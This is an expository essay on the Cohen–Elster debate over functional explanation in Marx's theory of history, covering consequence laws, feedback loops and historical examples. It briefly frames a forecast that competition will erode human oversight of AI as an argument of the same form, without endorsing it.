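# Functional Explanation in Marx's Theory of History: Cohen, Elster and the Argument that Competition Will Remove Human Oversight of AI

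## Marx's theory of history and the question about explanation

A functional explanation accounts for the existence or persistence of something by its effects. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and shoe factories are large because large factories make shoes cheaply. Biologists routinely give such explanations, but social scientists argue about them. One of the longest arguments concerns Karl Marx's theory of history, or historical materialism, which holds that the growth of technology shapes economic life and that economic life shapes law and politics. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) defended the theory by reading its main claims as functional explanations. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (born 1940) agreed that Marx had reasoned in this way, but thought that this was where Marx went wrong.

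Cohen and Elster disagreed about when a thing's effects can explain why it exists. A useful effect may be a lucky by-product, so pointing it out does not by itself explain why the thing exists. A nose holds up a pair of spectacles, for example, but nobody has a nose for that reason. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, a collection with essays by both men, describes the disagreement as narrow. Both wanted historical change to rest on what individuals rationally do, but they differed over whether anyone has to understand the small-scale mechanism before an event counts as explained.

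An argument about artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar form. Human oversight here means people's effective power to review, correct or stop what an AI system does. The argument is that oversight takes time and adds to wages, so an organisation that let its systems act unsupervised would outdo a rival that kept oversight, and competition will therefore eliminate the organisations that keep it or force them to drop it. This is a forecast, whereas most of Marx's claims concern the past, but the inference is of the same kind. The premise is that unsupervised operation would have a certain effect, a competitive advantage, and the conclusion is that unsupervised operation will spread. Someone who accepts the premise can still ask how the advantage would cause the spread.

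### Forces, relations and superstructure

Marx gave the most compact statement of his theory in the 1859 Preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, and Cohen built his reading on that text. In it, Marx names three groups of things.

The productive forces are what people use in production, including tools, machines, raw materials, premises and labour power, which is the strength, skill and technical knowledge of the workers. Cohen thought knowledge was the part most capable of growth, so that in later periods the development of the forces is largely the development of useful science. The relations of production are relations of effective power over those forces, and they determine who actually controls the land, the machines and the worker's capacity to work. Together, these relations make up a society's economic structure, or base. The superstructure consists of the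 legal, political and other non-economic institutions that Marx's theory explains by the economic structure. Its boundary is controversial, and Cohen defined it narrowly, including the law and the state but excluding art as such.

Since a producer may have all, some or no power over each of two things, nine combinations are possible. Cohen's essay in Roemer's collection picks out four that have mattered historically:

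| Producer | Power over own labour power | Power over the means of production used |
|---|---|---|
| Slave | None | None |
| Serf | Some | Some |
| Proletarian (wage worker) | All | None |
| Independent producer | All | All |

On a feudal manor, the productive forces are ploughs, oxen, fields and the peasants' knowledge of farming. The serf has some control over a strip of land and his own working week. The lord has the remaining control, including a claim to a fixed number of days of the serf's labour. The manorial court and the customary law of serfdom belong to the superstructure. In a cotton mill, the productive forces are the steam engine, the spindles and the workers' skill. The owner controls the machinery, and the workers control only their capacity to work, which they sell to him. The superstructure includes the law of property and contract, and the courts and police that enforce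 it.

Cohen held that the economic base consists only of relations of production, and that the productive forces lie beneath it, as the ground lies beneath a foundation. Many readers of Marx include the forces in the base because they matter so much in the theory, but Cohen thought this was a mistake.

The word "effective" in the definition of the relations also matters because it distinguishes power from legal right. Wolff (2011), in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, recounts an objection by the political theorist John Plamenatz, who argued that nobody can describe economic relations without using legal terms. A proletarian, for instance, is someone with the right to sell his labour, which a serf lacks. If Plamenatz was right, the base includes part of the superstructure and so cannot explain the superstructure independently. Cohen accepted that the base needs an independent description and tried to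 give one in terms of powers alone. In practice, a person can have a legal right without the matching power. If a farmer holds good title to a field that an armed neighbour ploughs every spring, the neighbour has power over the field despite the farmer's right to it, and only that power belongs to the base.

### The development thesis and the primacy thesis

Cohen took two claims to be central. The development thesis is, in the words of Cohen, that "the productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history". The primacy thesis is that a society has the kind of relations of production it has because its productive forces have reached a certain level. Alongside these stands a parallel claim about the next level up, that the economic structure explains the superstructure. (Wolff counts this as half of the primacy thesis, and other writers call it a second primacy thesis.)

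Cohen measured the growth of the productive forces by the amount of labour it takes to produce what the producers physically need to keep working. If that once took ten hours of a working day and now takes four, the forces have grown, and six hours are available for something else. He openly acknowledged that he chose this measure chiefly because it makes the theory's supposed match between levels of technology and types of society more plausible.

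Cohen explains the growth of the productive forces by appealing to human nature. People face scarcity, are clever enough to find ways of reducing it, and are rational enough to adopt those ways, more or less, when they find them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marx points out, a society may fail to do what would be rational for a single person, because its members cannot co-ordinate or because a ruling class prefers its own power to economic growth. Some societies may put religion or a traditional way of life first. Another philosopher, Joshua Cohen, objected that the historical record counts against the thesis, particularly the fall of the Roman Empire, after which productive power declined for a long time. The thesis is about a tendency, so one dark age does not refute it, but it loses content each time a defender excuses a long regression in this way.

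The primacy thesis links levels of technology to types of society through the surplus, which is what remains once the producers' needs are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) sets out Cohen's sequence. Without a surplus, no one can live off other people's labour, so society has no classes. A modest surplus can support an exploiting class, as in slave and feudal societies, but not capitalist accumulation. A moderately high surplus makes capitalism possible. A massive one, which Marx expected capitalism to create, would allow a modern classless society. At each stage, the relations of production last as long as they help the productive forces grow. When they begin to hold back, or "fetter", that growth, a revolution replaces them. Marx wrote more bluntly in *The Poverty of Philosophy* that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the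 steam mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist.

The historian Robert Brenner, in the same collection as Cohen's essay, defends nearly the opposite of Cohen's view. He argues that sustained economic growth began only after property relations had changed, and that they changed as an unintended result of conflicts between lords and peasants. On his account, property relations explain the growth of the productive forces.

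### The priority puzzle

Brenner's reversal is tempting because Marx himself supplied much of the evidence for it. Marx often insisted that the relations of production affect the forces. Mill owners who must undersell one another have a reason to buy better machines that a feudal lord living off compulsory labour largely lacks. The law similarly affects the relations of production. If a crowd tries to take over a factory, the owner relies on the law, and on the state that enforces it, to keep control. His legal right gives him his economic power. Cohen generalised the point, arguing that people in a law-abiding society have their economic powers because they have their legal rights.

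So the theory contains four claims:

- The level of the productive forces explains the economic structure.
- The economic structure explains the superstructure.
- The economic structure promotes the growth of the productive forces.
- The superstructure stabilises the economic structure.

If Marx's claims are statements of ordinary cause and effect, they describe a world in which technology, property and law all influence one another. That description may well be accurate, but it gives Marx no grounds for saying that technology comes first, or that the economy comes before the law.

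Marxists had proposed several solutions to this problem, and Cohen thought all of them inadequate. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, wrote that the economy is decisive in the last resort, but did not explain what that meant. Others suggested that the base has priority because it limits what the superstructure can be like, but the superstructure limits the base too. Still others treated the claims about priority as hints for research, which avoids the problem only by no longer asserting that the base has priority.

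Cohen's solution was to say that the explanations are functional. The factory owner does get his power from his right, but that right belongs to a system of property law. Cohen proposed that this system exists because it would sustain an economy in which people like the owner hold such power. The law's effect on the economy is then no longer a problem for the theory, because that effect explains the law, and a law with no effect on the economy could not be explained this way.

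The same kind of explanation applies one level down, where it can be stated as an argument with two premises. The first is that the level of productive power determines which relations of production would raise that level further. The second is that relations which would raise productive power come to exist, and last, because they would raise it. It follows that the level of productive power explains the relations, which is the primacy thesis. Both premises are needed. Cohen observed that if a society's dominant ideology, for example, determined which relations would raise productive power, relations might still exist because they raise it, but the ideology would explain them and the productive forces would lose their primacy.

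This is a good argument that the four claims can be true together, but a much weaker argument that any of them is true. Cohen defends the functional reading on the grounds that he knows of no other reading that makes Marx consistent, and a reader with no stake in Marx's consistency can drop one of the claims, as Brenner does. Cohen also admitted that neither he nor anyone else had a good account of how an economic structure's usefulness to the productive forces brings that structure into being.

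### Causal, intentional and functional explanation

Elster's complaint starts from that admission. In his essay in Roemer's collection, he distinguishes explanation by causes, by intended consequences and by actual consequences. To see the difference, suppose that large factories replace a region's small shoe workshops over thirty years.

A causal explanation cites something earlier that produced the change. For example, a railway arrived and brought orders too large for a workshop to fill. An intentional explanation cites what people were trying to achieve, such as when the owners built bigger premises because they expected them to lower the cost of each pair of shoes. A functional explanation cites the benefit itself, so the factories are large because large factories make shoes more cheaply.

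The intentional explanation is easily confused with the functional one, but either can be true when the other is false. The owners might have built large factories to save money and then saved nothing. Their intention would still explain the factories, but the functional explanation would be false because there was no benefit. Or the owners might have wanted only the prestige of a big factory and never thought about costs. Then an intention to save money could not explain the factories, but the functional explanation might still be true if something other than the owners' plans connects low costs with the spread of large factories. Cohen was willing, given the right evidence, to assert the functional explanation before anyone had found that connection, whereas Elster wanted to see how the effect feeds back to its cause.

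Elster's demand rests on a more general doctrine, methodological individualism, which holds that social phenomena must be explained in terms of individual people's actions, beliefs, desires and relations to one another. On this view, an explanation of a strike has to show why these particular workers walked out, though it may mention their relations to other people, such as who employs them.

### The course of the debate

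The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces the doctrine to the sociologist Max Weber and describes how Friedrich von Hayek and Karl Popper later used it to criticize Marxism from outside. Elster's use of it was friendlier to Marxism. He and Cohen both belonged to the group later known as analytical Marxists, who studied Marx's questions using the ordinary methods of philosophy and economics.

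Cohen had sketched the functional reading in a 1970 paper replying to Plamenatz and another critic, H. B. Acton. He developed it fully in *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978). While writing the book, he was sure that Marx's theory was correct, but Wolff reports that afterwards he did not know how to tell whether it was true.

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a study of rationality and its limits, included a criticism of functional explanation in the social sciences. Elster and Cohen debated each other directly in 1980, when *Political Studies* published Elster's discussion of Cohen's book, followed immediately by Cohen's reply.

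The argument widened two years later, when *Theory and Society* published a symposium (Volume 11, Issue 4, 1982) that opened with Elster's "Marxism, functionalism, and game theory". Elster now went beyond objecting to functional explanation and urged Marxists to replace it with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Cohen replied that game theory could help explain the struggles between classes but not why their long-run outcome went one way rather than another. The other contributions included "Functionalist Marxism rehabilitated". Elster's fullest statement was *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), which applied the demand for individual-level mechanisms to Marx's work as a whole.

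## Cohen's account: explaining an institution by the effects it would have

Cohen agreed that an event cannot literally be explained by its effects, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. If a town builds a bridge in May and its trade picks up in August, the increase in trade cannot have caused the town to build the bridge. Functional explanations seem to break this rule, so Cohen needed a fact about trade that was already true in April, before the work started.

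Cohen appealed to a dispositional fact, namely that if a thing of a given kind came about, it would have a certain effect. Sugar, for example, is soluble even while it is still in the packet. Similarly, it may be true in April that a bridge would increase the town's trade, given its river, its slow ferry and the markets on both banks. This fact about the town holds before the bridge is built, so it can help to bring the bridge about without an effect preceding its cause.

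Rendueles (2006), in *Explicación funcional y sociología popular*, connects the idea with Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who taught Cohen. Ryle had pointed out that many everyday descriptions of people describe dispositions rather than episodes. A woman who knows German need not be speaking it now, but she could if the occasion arose. Rendueles applies this to the most familiar example in the literature, the rain dance of the Hopi, who supposedly perform it because it holds the community together. (The anthropologist Mary Douglas complained that writers keep using this example, sometimes with notable anthropological inaccuracy.) On Cohen's reading, the dance occurs because the society was already in a condition in which a dance would make people more cohesive. The cohesion that follows doesn't explain the dance and is only evidence of that earlier condition.

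### The form of a consequence law

A dispositional fact on its own explains nothing. It may be true for three hundred years that a bridge would help a town's trade, and no bridge appears. To get from the disposition to the thing, Cohen needed a generalisation that connects them, which he called a consequence law. It has this form:

> If it is the case that an E at t1 would bring about an F at t2, then an E occurs at t3.

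E and F stand for types of event and the t's for times. The first half is the dispositional fact, and the E in it is hypothetical, so it need not have happened at t1. The E in the second half actually occurs. For bridges, a law of this form would be that whenever a bridge would increase a town's trade, the town gets a bridge. This is surely false, since many towns that would gain trade from a bridge don't have one, and it gives some idea of how strong a claim a consequence law is.

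Rendueles abbreviates the form as (E→F)→E, where the inner arrow has to mean "would bring about". E→F is then a causal claim, which can be true or false whether or not E ever occurs. If the arrow were instead the "if... then" of elementary logic, E→F would be true whenever E is false. The whole formula would then be false whenever E is false and true whenever E is true, so it would be equivalent to the bare statement that E happens, whatever F is.

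Cohen wanted laws because he accepted a view of explanation that philosophers usually credit to Carl Hempel, on which to explain an event is to bring it under a general law. Why did this rod get longer? Metals expand when heated, the rod is metal, and someone heated it. A functional explanation of the size of firms has the same parts:

1. Whenever larger firms would produce more cheaply in an industry, firms in that industry grow.
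2. Larger firms would produce more cheaply in this industry.
3. So firms in this industry grow.

The first line is the consequence law and the second is the dispositional fact. Neither refers to an event later than the growth. Cohen held that if both are true, the growth is explained, even if nobody yet knows how the disposition produced it.

Such laws face a problem when several things would have the same effect. Suppose a dance, a feast or a football match would each make a community more cohesive. A law for each would predict all three. If the community only dances, the laws about feasts and matches are false, and anyone who still believes the law about dances has to find something special about dancing. One remedy is to widen E to cover any shared ceremony. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of graduate students' comments on this debate with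 their teacher's replies, takes roughly this approach, holding that the consequence explains why a society has one of the possible means, while chance may settle which. This seems reasonable, but the explanation no longer accounts for why the community's ceremony is a dance.

In *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (1993), Justin Schwartz argued that Cohen's law-based view of explanation cannot adequately account for functional explanation. He added that defenders of functional explanation would do better with Elster's view, that to explain something is to exhibit a mechanism. If so, Cohen was right to defend functional explanation, but Elster's view of explanation supports it better than Cohen's own.

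### How lower costs could make firms larger

Cohen's working example is an industry in which the average size of firms grows because larger firms would have lower costs. To use invented figures, suppose a shoe workshop with ten workers makes a pair for ten shillings, and a factory with two hundred would make it for seven. The saving of three shillings is available even while every firm in the trade is still a workshop. If shoe firms, and firms in similar trades, have tended to grow when such a saving was available and to stay the same size when it was not, that is some evidence for a consequence law. Under that law, the potential saving explains why the workshops grew into factories.

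This does not yet explain how the saving could lead anyone to build a factory. Cohen used the term "elaboration" for a fuller account of how a disposition brings something about. In a 1980 letter to The New York Review of Books, he said that he did not credit Marx with describing the mechanisms behind Marx's explanations, and that he had tried to fill the gap in a chapter of his own book. He distinguished purposive, Darwinian, Lamarckian and self-deceptive elaborations, and the shoe trade can illustrate each.

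In a purposive elaboration, the owners work out or hear from others that a factory would save three shillings a pair, and they build for that reason. Their belief links the disposition to the factories, so it has to depend on the fact. Suppose a machine salesman lied to them about the saving and happened to be right. If they would have believed him whether or not the saving existed, the real saving did nothing to bring the factories about.

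Rendueles doubts that the explanation in cases like this is still functional. His example is a general rise in wages, which costs each employer money but benefits employers as a class by keeping society stable. If a government raised wages to protect the economy, he argues, its decision explains the rise, and adding that the rise was good for capitalism only obscures the account and encourages conspiracy theories. He is probably right about a single decision, but a functional description is more useful when the pattern repeats. If governments of different parties, reasoning in different ways, kept raising wages whenever unrest would otherwise damage the economy, a list of their decisions would leave out what those decisions had in common.

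In the Darwinian version, nobody needs to know about the saving. Some owners enlarge their shops out of vanity, or because they have four sons to employ, and others stay small from habit. The enlarged firms can sell at eight shillings, so the workshops, whose costs are ten, close. After twenty years the typical firm is large because large firms make shoes more cheaply, though no owner expanded for that reason. Every step still depends on people's choices, including those of the customers. The Wisconsin teacher makes the same point about markets in general: managers, owners, buyers and sellers all act, but nobody need have chosen the surviving traits for the sake of profit.

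The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals acquire useful traits during their lives and pass them on to their young. Firms can change in a similar way. A shoe workshop takes on two extra stitchers in a busy month, and the cost of each pair falls a little. Cheaper shoes bring in more orders, until the workshop runs out of space and the owner builds another room, without ever having compared a workshop with a factory. When his foreman leaves to set up his own business, the foreman copies the enlarged shop because it is the only sort he knows. The trade changes because existing firms change and new ones copy them, and no firm has to fail.

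The self-deceptive elaboration resembles the purposive one, except that people hide the purpose from themselves. An owner who would be ashamed to ruin his neighbours tells himself that he is building for the glory of the town, though his civic pride is strongest when machinery is cheap. This account is a little contrived for shoe factories but more plausible for beliefs, where a Marxist has most use for it. The members of a class take up a doctrine because it justifies their position, but sincerely think they hold it because it is true.

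These stories lead to different predictions. If costs rose as a shop grew from ten workers to fifty and fell only after that, an owner with good accounts could still jump straight to two hundred. The Lamarckian shop, which adds one stitcher at a time and only when that pays, would stay at ten. The same consequence law could therefore hold in one trade and fail in another that offers identical savings, because savings affect what people do in different ways in the two trades.

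### Marx's two claims in this form

Both levels of explanation in Marx's theory fit the schema. At the lower level, E is the arrival of a certain kind of relations of production and F is growth in the productive forces. If relations of that kind would make the forces grow, given their current level, the society comes to have them. At the upper level, E is a kind of law or state and F is the stability of the economic structure.

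A steam-driven cotton mill illustrates the lower level. The engine pays for itself only if workers turn up every morning and the owner can hire more of them when trade is good. Serfs who owe their lord three days a week and may not leave his land are of little use to the mill owner. So once people know how to build such engines, wage labour would raise output further and serfdom would not. This is true even in a country that does not yet have any mills. It is true because of what the engines can do and what people know, that is, because of the productive forces.

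To illustrate the upper level, suppose that a statute in the same country forbids labourers to leave their parish. Mill owners cannot find enough workers, and any magistrate can enforce the law against owners who hire runaways. Replacing the statute with a law of free contract would make the owners' control of the mills more secure. Cohen's second claim is that the new law replaces the old one because it would have this effect.

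The priority puzzle was that relations affect forces and law affects the economy, so Marx seemed unjustified in calling the forces or the economy primary. Cohen treats these influences as the effect, F, that his schema requires. Wage labour does make the productive forces grow, so relations causally influence forces. But the level of the forces had already determined that wage labour, rather than serfdom, would make them grow, and this earlier fact explains why the society has wage labour. Both claims can be true because they concern different facts at different times.

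Tollefson thinks that Cohen did make sense of Marx on this point, but remains unsure whether one can sharply distinguish the elements of a society that determine others from the elements they determine. A bridge can cause trade because the two are separate things. But if the mill owner's control of his mill partly consists in the courts' readiness to evict trespassers, then saying that such courts would stabilise his control is no more a causal claim than saying that a wall would stabilise the house it is part of. Cohen's attempt to describe economic power without legal terms, made in reply to Plamenatz, therefore has to succeed before the schema can apply to law.

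The idea that certain relations "would make the forces grow" is also somewhat loose. Wolff reports a complaint by the philosopher Richard Miller that it is unclear whether relations fetter the forces only when growth stops, or already when other relations would produce faster growth. The meaning of F depends on which is right. If F is any growth, several kinds of society may qualify at once, and the law predicts all of them. If F is more growth than any alternative would give, only the best qualifies, but a historian then has to compare the England of 1800 with versions of England that never existed. Miller also asked about a society that develops its productive forces quickly but uses them badly. Cohen broadly accepted that he had left the matter unclear and wrote a long clarification.

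The schema itself does not favour technology, however. Marx remarked in *Capital* that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 for the sole purpose of arming capital against workers' revolts. Someone who accepts consequence laws could put this in Cohen's form by saying that certain machines come into use because they would strengthen the owners' control. Here the relations of production explain the productive forces, and the explanation is as well formed as Cohen's own. The primacy of the forces therefore depends on which consequence laws are true, and that can be established only from historical evidence.

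### Calvinism and capitalism

In another passage of *Capital*, Marx observes that Protestantism played an important part in the birth of capital by turning almost all the traditional holidays into working days. The usual example is Calvinism, the branch of Protestantism that follows John Calvin, which praised hard work and disapproved of idleness and display. It is easy to confuse the claim that Calvinism helped capitalism with the claim that it spread because it helped capitalism or, in Cohen's more careful version, because the situation was such that it would help capitalism.

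The first claim could be true even if preachers had spread the religion by conviction, or princes by force, and employers had just been lucky. In the Wisconsin comments, a student recalls a cereal advertisement that cited research in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. The teacher replies that this is only a claim about what breakfast does, and that a functional explanation would have to use that effect to explain why children eat breakfast. Good marks, however many, would not establish that explanation. Similarly, a historian could prove that Calvinism made towns rich without explaining why they were Calvinist.

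Cohen came to think that Marx's theory needs the second claim only for part of Protestantism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analytical Marxism describes his distinction between an inclusive historical materialism, which tries to explain all the main features of non-economic life by material and economic development, and a restricted one, which tries to explain only those that would otherwise seem to control that development. Suppose that Protestantism took hold for reasons unconnected with the economy and transformed religious life in Europe. That would be a problem for the inclusive theory, but not for the restricted one unless Protestantism also had large economic effects. Even then, defenders of the restricted theory could reply that the features with economic effects arose because they tended to have those effects. People may have become Protestants out of fear for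 their souls, and Protestantism may still have lost its saints' days because employers would gain from the extra work.

According to the Wisconsin comments, Cohen's reply to Elster in *Theory and Society* proposed testing such an explanation by looking for "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances". A consonant instance would be a place where Calvinism would have helped commerce and did spread, and the Dutch trading towns are the obvious candidates. Venice looks discrepant, because it had many merchants and bankers but stayed Catholic. Scotland was poor and mostly rural when it adopted Calvinism in 1560. It does not refute the consequence law, which covers only places where a religion would help commerce. But it does show that Calvinism could spread for other reasons, and those reasons may have applied in Holland too.

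Even many consonant instances can mislead. The student adds that social class turned out to explain the result in the breakfast case. Besides merchants, trading towns had printers and people who could read, and Calvinism, as a religion of the book, might have done well among readers whether or not it helped business. To separate the effects of trade and literacy, a historian would want to compare towns with much trade and few readers to towns with many readers and little trade. If Calvinism did better in the towns with many readers, the economic explanation would lose most of its support.

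Better evidence might come from inside the religion. If the restricted theory is right, the commercially useful parts of Calvinism should have spread independently of the rest. Congregations in weaving towns should have dropped the saints' days earlier and more firmly than remote farming parishes did, even though both held the same doctrine of predestination. A historian might also look for signs of one of Cohen's elaborations, such as letters in which employers calculate the gain from six more working days, or a marked tendency among employers to find the arguments against saints' days convincing just when orders were heavy. If the useful and useless doctrines spread together everywhere, it would be hard to see what the appeal to economic effects had added.

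### Cohen's revision of 1982

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, Cohen said that functional explanations are consequence explanations, which explain a thing by its propensity to have a certain kind of effect. He also argued that natural selection supports such explanations in biology, and he used biology to show that they were legitimate. His 1982 article in *Inquiry*, "Functional Explanation, Consequence Explanation, and Marxism", revises part of this view. It contrasts functional explanation with consequence explanation and questions whether evolutionary biology supports functional explanations. It still defends the thesis that historical materialism offers functional or consequence explanations, and it defends consequence explanation against metaphysical and epistemological doubts.

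An exchange in The New York Review of Books two years earlier shows why biology is less help than it seems. In a letter replying to the philosopher Peter Singer's review of his book, Cohen maintained that species have their valuable features because those features are valuable, and that Darwin had vindicated such explanations by finding the mechanism behind them. Singer answered that a Darwinian need not mention value to the species. To explain the giraffe's neck, a Darwinian need only say how differences in neck length among earlier giraffes affected their chances of surviving and reproducing.

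If Singer is right, the giraffe's long neck is explained by its history rather than by a disposition. If every tall tree in Africa died tomorrow, long necks would no longer help giraffes, but giraffes would still have them for the same reason as before. The disposition can also be present without producing the feature. Antelopes in a herd might do very well with longer necks, but if no calf with a longer neck is ever born, natural selection has no variation to work on. So "whenever a feature would help, the species acquires it" is false as a law of biology.

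The Darwinian elaboration of the shoe trade has the same weakness, because competition can favour larger workshops only after some owners have enlarged theirs, for whatever reason. If every shoemaker in the district is too poor or too cautious to take on an eleventh hand, the workshops will stay small, even though larger ones would save the three shillings.

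## Elster's objection: the missing feedback from effect to cause

Elster had his own answer to the problem that effects come after their causes. In his essay in Roemer's collection, he says that a functional explanation has to concern a pattern of behaviour, not a single event. If people behave in some way this year, and the results lead them or others to behave similarly next year, the results help to explain why the pattern continues.

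A feedback loop is a causal path by which an effect of a practice sustains the practice. Suppose, for example, that merchants pay a toll to cross a town's bridge, and that the town spends the tolls on repairs every spring. After a century, the trade that crosses the bridge helps to explain why it is still standing. If the merchants moved to another road, the tolls would stop and the bridge would eventually fall down.

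In the London Review of Books in 1983, Elster wrote that explaining something by its consequences is not absurd, provided that someone also describes how the consequences feed back and help to keep it going. He complained that social scientists, Marxist or not, often show that an institution benefits someone and then assume that they have explained it.

### The five conditions

Elster spelled out what a functional explanation requires in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). The sociologists Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, reproduce his list and then criticise it. According to Elster, a function F explains an institution or pattern of behaviour X, for a group Z, if and only if:

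1. X has the effect F.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The people in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. F maintains X through a feedback loop that passes through Z.

An imaginary village can satisfy all five. The villagers leave each field unsown every seventh year because they believe a god requires it. This restores the soil, so the other six harvests are larger, but the villagers attribute this to the weather. Families that keep the custom can feed more children, who grow up to keep it too. Families that ignore it run short of food and move away. After some generations nearly everyone rests the fields, partly because doing so makes the harvests larger.

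The requirement that F be a real effect excludes coincidences. If a river left fresh silt on the fields every spring, the harvests might have been just as good without the custom.

Because the list requires a benefit to Z, the theorist must say who gains. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa count this as a merit, because it rules out vague claims about the needs of "society" and because one group may gain from a practice that harms another. For example, a custom that fed the priests and starved the farmers could have a function for the priests.

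People can recognise an effect of their actions without intending it. A pious farmer may notice that a rested field yields more, yet rest it only for the sake of his god. Elster took this pair of conditions from the sociologist Robert Merton, who called effects that participants intend and recognise "manifest functions" and effects they neither intend nor recognise "latent functions". By restricting functional explanation to latent functions, Elster kept it separate from intentional explanation.

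The feedback condition matters most, because without it the custom's benefits don't explain why it survives. Suppose that no family ever grows or leaves because of its harvests, and that the custom survives because the priests fine anyone who ploughs in the seventh year. The larger harvests are still unintended and unrecognised, but they are now just a lucky by-product. The feedback also has to run through the people whose benefit is supposed to explain the custom, in this case the villagers. If a landlord noticed the good harvests and enforced the custom to raise his rents, it would persist because of what it did for him, whatever it did for the villagers.

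### Why the loop is usually missing

Elster's examples in the London Review of Books include Marxist sociologists who explain crime, schooling and mental illness by their stabilising influence on capitalism. They claim, for instance, that schools exist in their present form because they turn children into docile workers.

Suppose that schools do have this effect and that employers gain from it. A defender of the explanation still has to show how the employers' gain influences the people who run the schools. Perhaps employers support higher taxes for strict schools, or complain to the school board when a school's leavers turn out unruly. Either story could be true, and a historian could look for evidence in the board's minutes, but the usual explanation ends with the employers' gain. With crime, it is hard even to imagine how a benefit to employers could lead to more of it. Burglars may draw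 public anger away from employers, but that does not obviously cause anyone to commit another burglary.

Elster's objection does not apply to much of Marx's social theory. Marx held, for example, that people in a market economy mistake relations between people for relations between things, an illusion he called commodity fetishism. Erik Olin Wright, the sociologist who taught the seminar recorded in the University of Wisconsin–Madison comments, explains that Elster had no problem with this theory. Elster could even accept that the illusion helps keep capitalism stable, if that is a fortunate accident. But he rejected the further claim that the illusion exists partly because it keeps capitalism stable.

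In other cases there may be a feedback loop, but it runs through a different group. In a letter of 1870, Marx wrote that English workers hated Irish workers as competitors who lowered their standard of living, and that this hatred was the secret of the English working class's weakness. He added that the ruling classes kept it alive through the press, the pulpit and the comic papers. Elster, in Roemer's collection, applies the sociologist Georg Simmel's distinction between someone who starts a quarrel to profit from it and a bystander who merely profits. He thinks the capitalists were mostly bystanders; ruling classes, he says, can exploit prejudices but cannot create them. English workers were frustrated at being under someone else's power, and felt better if they could draw the main line in society below themselves instead of above.

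Elster gives little evidence for this psychological story, and newspaper owners may well have known what they were doing. But his account does describe a possible feedback loop. The prejudice comforts the English worker, and the comfort gives him a reason to hold on to it. The benefit to his employer plays no part in this loop. Elster adds in his London Review article that workers sometimes unite with capitalists in their own region against the workers and capitalists of another, and it is unclear how such a division serves capitalists as a class.

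### Upward mobility

In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx observes that a ruling class becomes more stable and more dangerous the more it can absorb the ablest members of the class it rules. His examples are a poor but talented man who gets credit and becomes a capitalist, and the medieval Church, which recruited clever boys regardless of birth. Here X is upward mobility, Z is the ruling class, and F is the strength that class gains.

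A bishop who met a gifted peasant boy could send him to school for the good of the Church, but the capitalists had no one to recruit talent for the good of their class. A banker lends to a talented man because he expects to be repaid with interest, and the established mill owners would probably prefer not to have another competitor. Elster makes the same point about Marxist accounts of invention when he objects that capital is not a collective actor with "eyes that see and hands that move".

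Something else therefore has to connect the ruling class's gain with further mobility. In his essay in Roemer's collection, Elster describes a loop that would do it:

1. Able people move up from the exploited class, and the regime becomes more prosperous.
2. Prosperity makes the regime seem legitimate.
3. People who accept the regime try to improve their own position instead of joining a revolt.
4. Prosperity also creates more openings higher up.
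5. The desire to rise and the openings together produce more upward mobility.

Elster uses this example to show what a complete loop looks like, and does not offer historical evidence that it ever operated. Each step could fail. Prosperity might create many openings, but the owners' sons might fill them. Or a regime that seems legitimate might make people content to stay where they are.

Even if workers keep moving up, the talent of those promoted earlier may not be the reason. Suppose railways are spreading and the companies need thousands of managers. Workers would then move up whether or not those promoted earlier had strengthened the ruling class. A historian could test this by looking for countries where the promoted workers managed badly. If Elster's loop was operating, mobility should have declined there. If mobility continued at the same rate, the railways would be a better explanation.

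### The state and the long run

Until about 1850, Marx regarded the state in capitalist countries as a tool of the capitalist class. It protected capitalists from the workers and from individual capitalists whose short-sightedness endangered the rest. This view became harder to believe after Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, seized full power in 1851 and dissolved the parliament in which the bourgeoisie had governed. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, Marx argued that the bourgeoisie's own interests required it to lose political power. He wrote that "in order to save its purse, it must forfeit the crown". On Elster's reading, Marx came to think that the state can act independently of the capitalists, but has this independence because it benefits them.

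In 1847, for example, the British Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours, over the protests of many mill owners. A Marxist can say that the Act served the owners in the long run, because exhausted workers die young and desperate ones revolt. That may be true, but if Parliament had rejected the bill, the same Marxist could have said that it was protecting the owners' profits. Elster (1984), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, calls this kind of reasoning "heads I win, tails you lose". The theorist counts any immediate help the state gives capitalists as evidence for the theory, and if the state harms them now, looks further ahead until a benefit appears.

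The theorist can choose which beneficiary to consider, as well as which date. The University of Wisconsin–Madison comments summarise a passage from Elster's *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) that lists three interests a state action might serve. An individual capitalist wants profit regardless of the consequences. The capitalist class may need to restrain that greed. "Capital", meaning the system as a whole, may need the state to keep its distance even from the class, so that people keep seeing the system as legitimate. With three beneficiaries and two time horizons, a theorist has six places to look for a benefit and could find one for almost any law.

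Elster is a little milder in his later essay, where he concedes that it would be an exaggeration to say that anything can be shown to benefit anything. He still thinks that the freedom to choose a time horizon has made Marxists careless. The concession seems right, because a theorist can fix the time horizon in advance. Someone could have said in 1847 that by 1860 the mill owners would be richer than they would have been without the Act. Historians might have trouble checking this claim, but it could turn out to be false. Even if it were true, it would establish only that the Act benefited the owners, and the explanation would still lack any feedback from that benefit to the Act.

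Elster also thought the appeal to the long run was inconsistent with functional explanation. If the state survives through its effects on capitalists, a policy that hurts them should lead to its own removal before the gains arrive. Under the Ten Hours Act, the owners lose money from the first week. If losing money leads them to get the Act repealed, they never see the benefits. If it doesn't, it is unclear why gaining money later would lead them to defend it.

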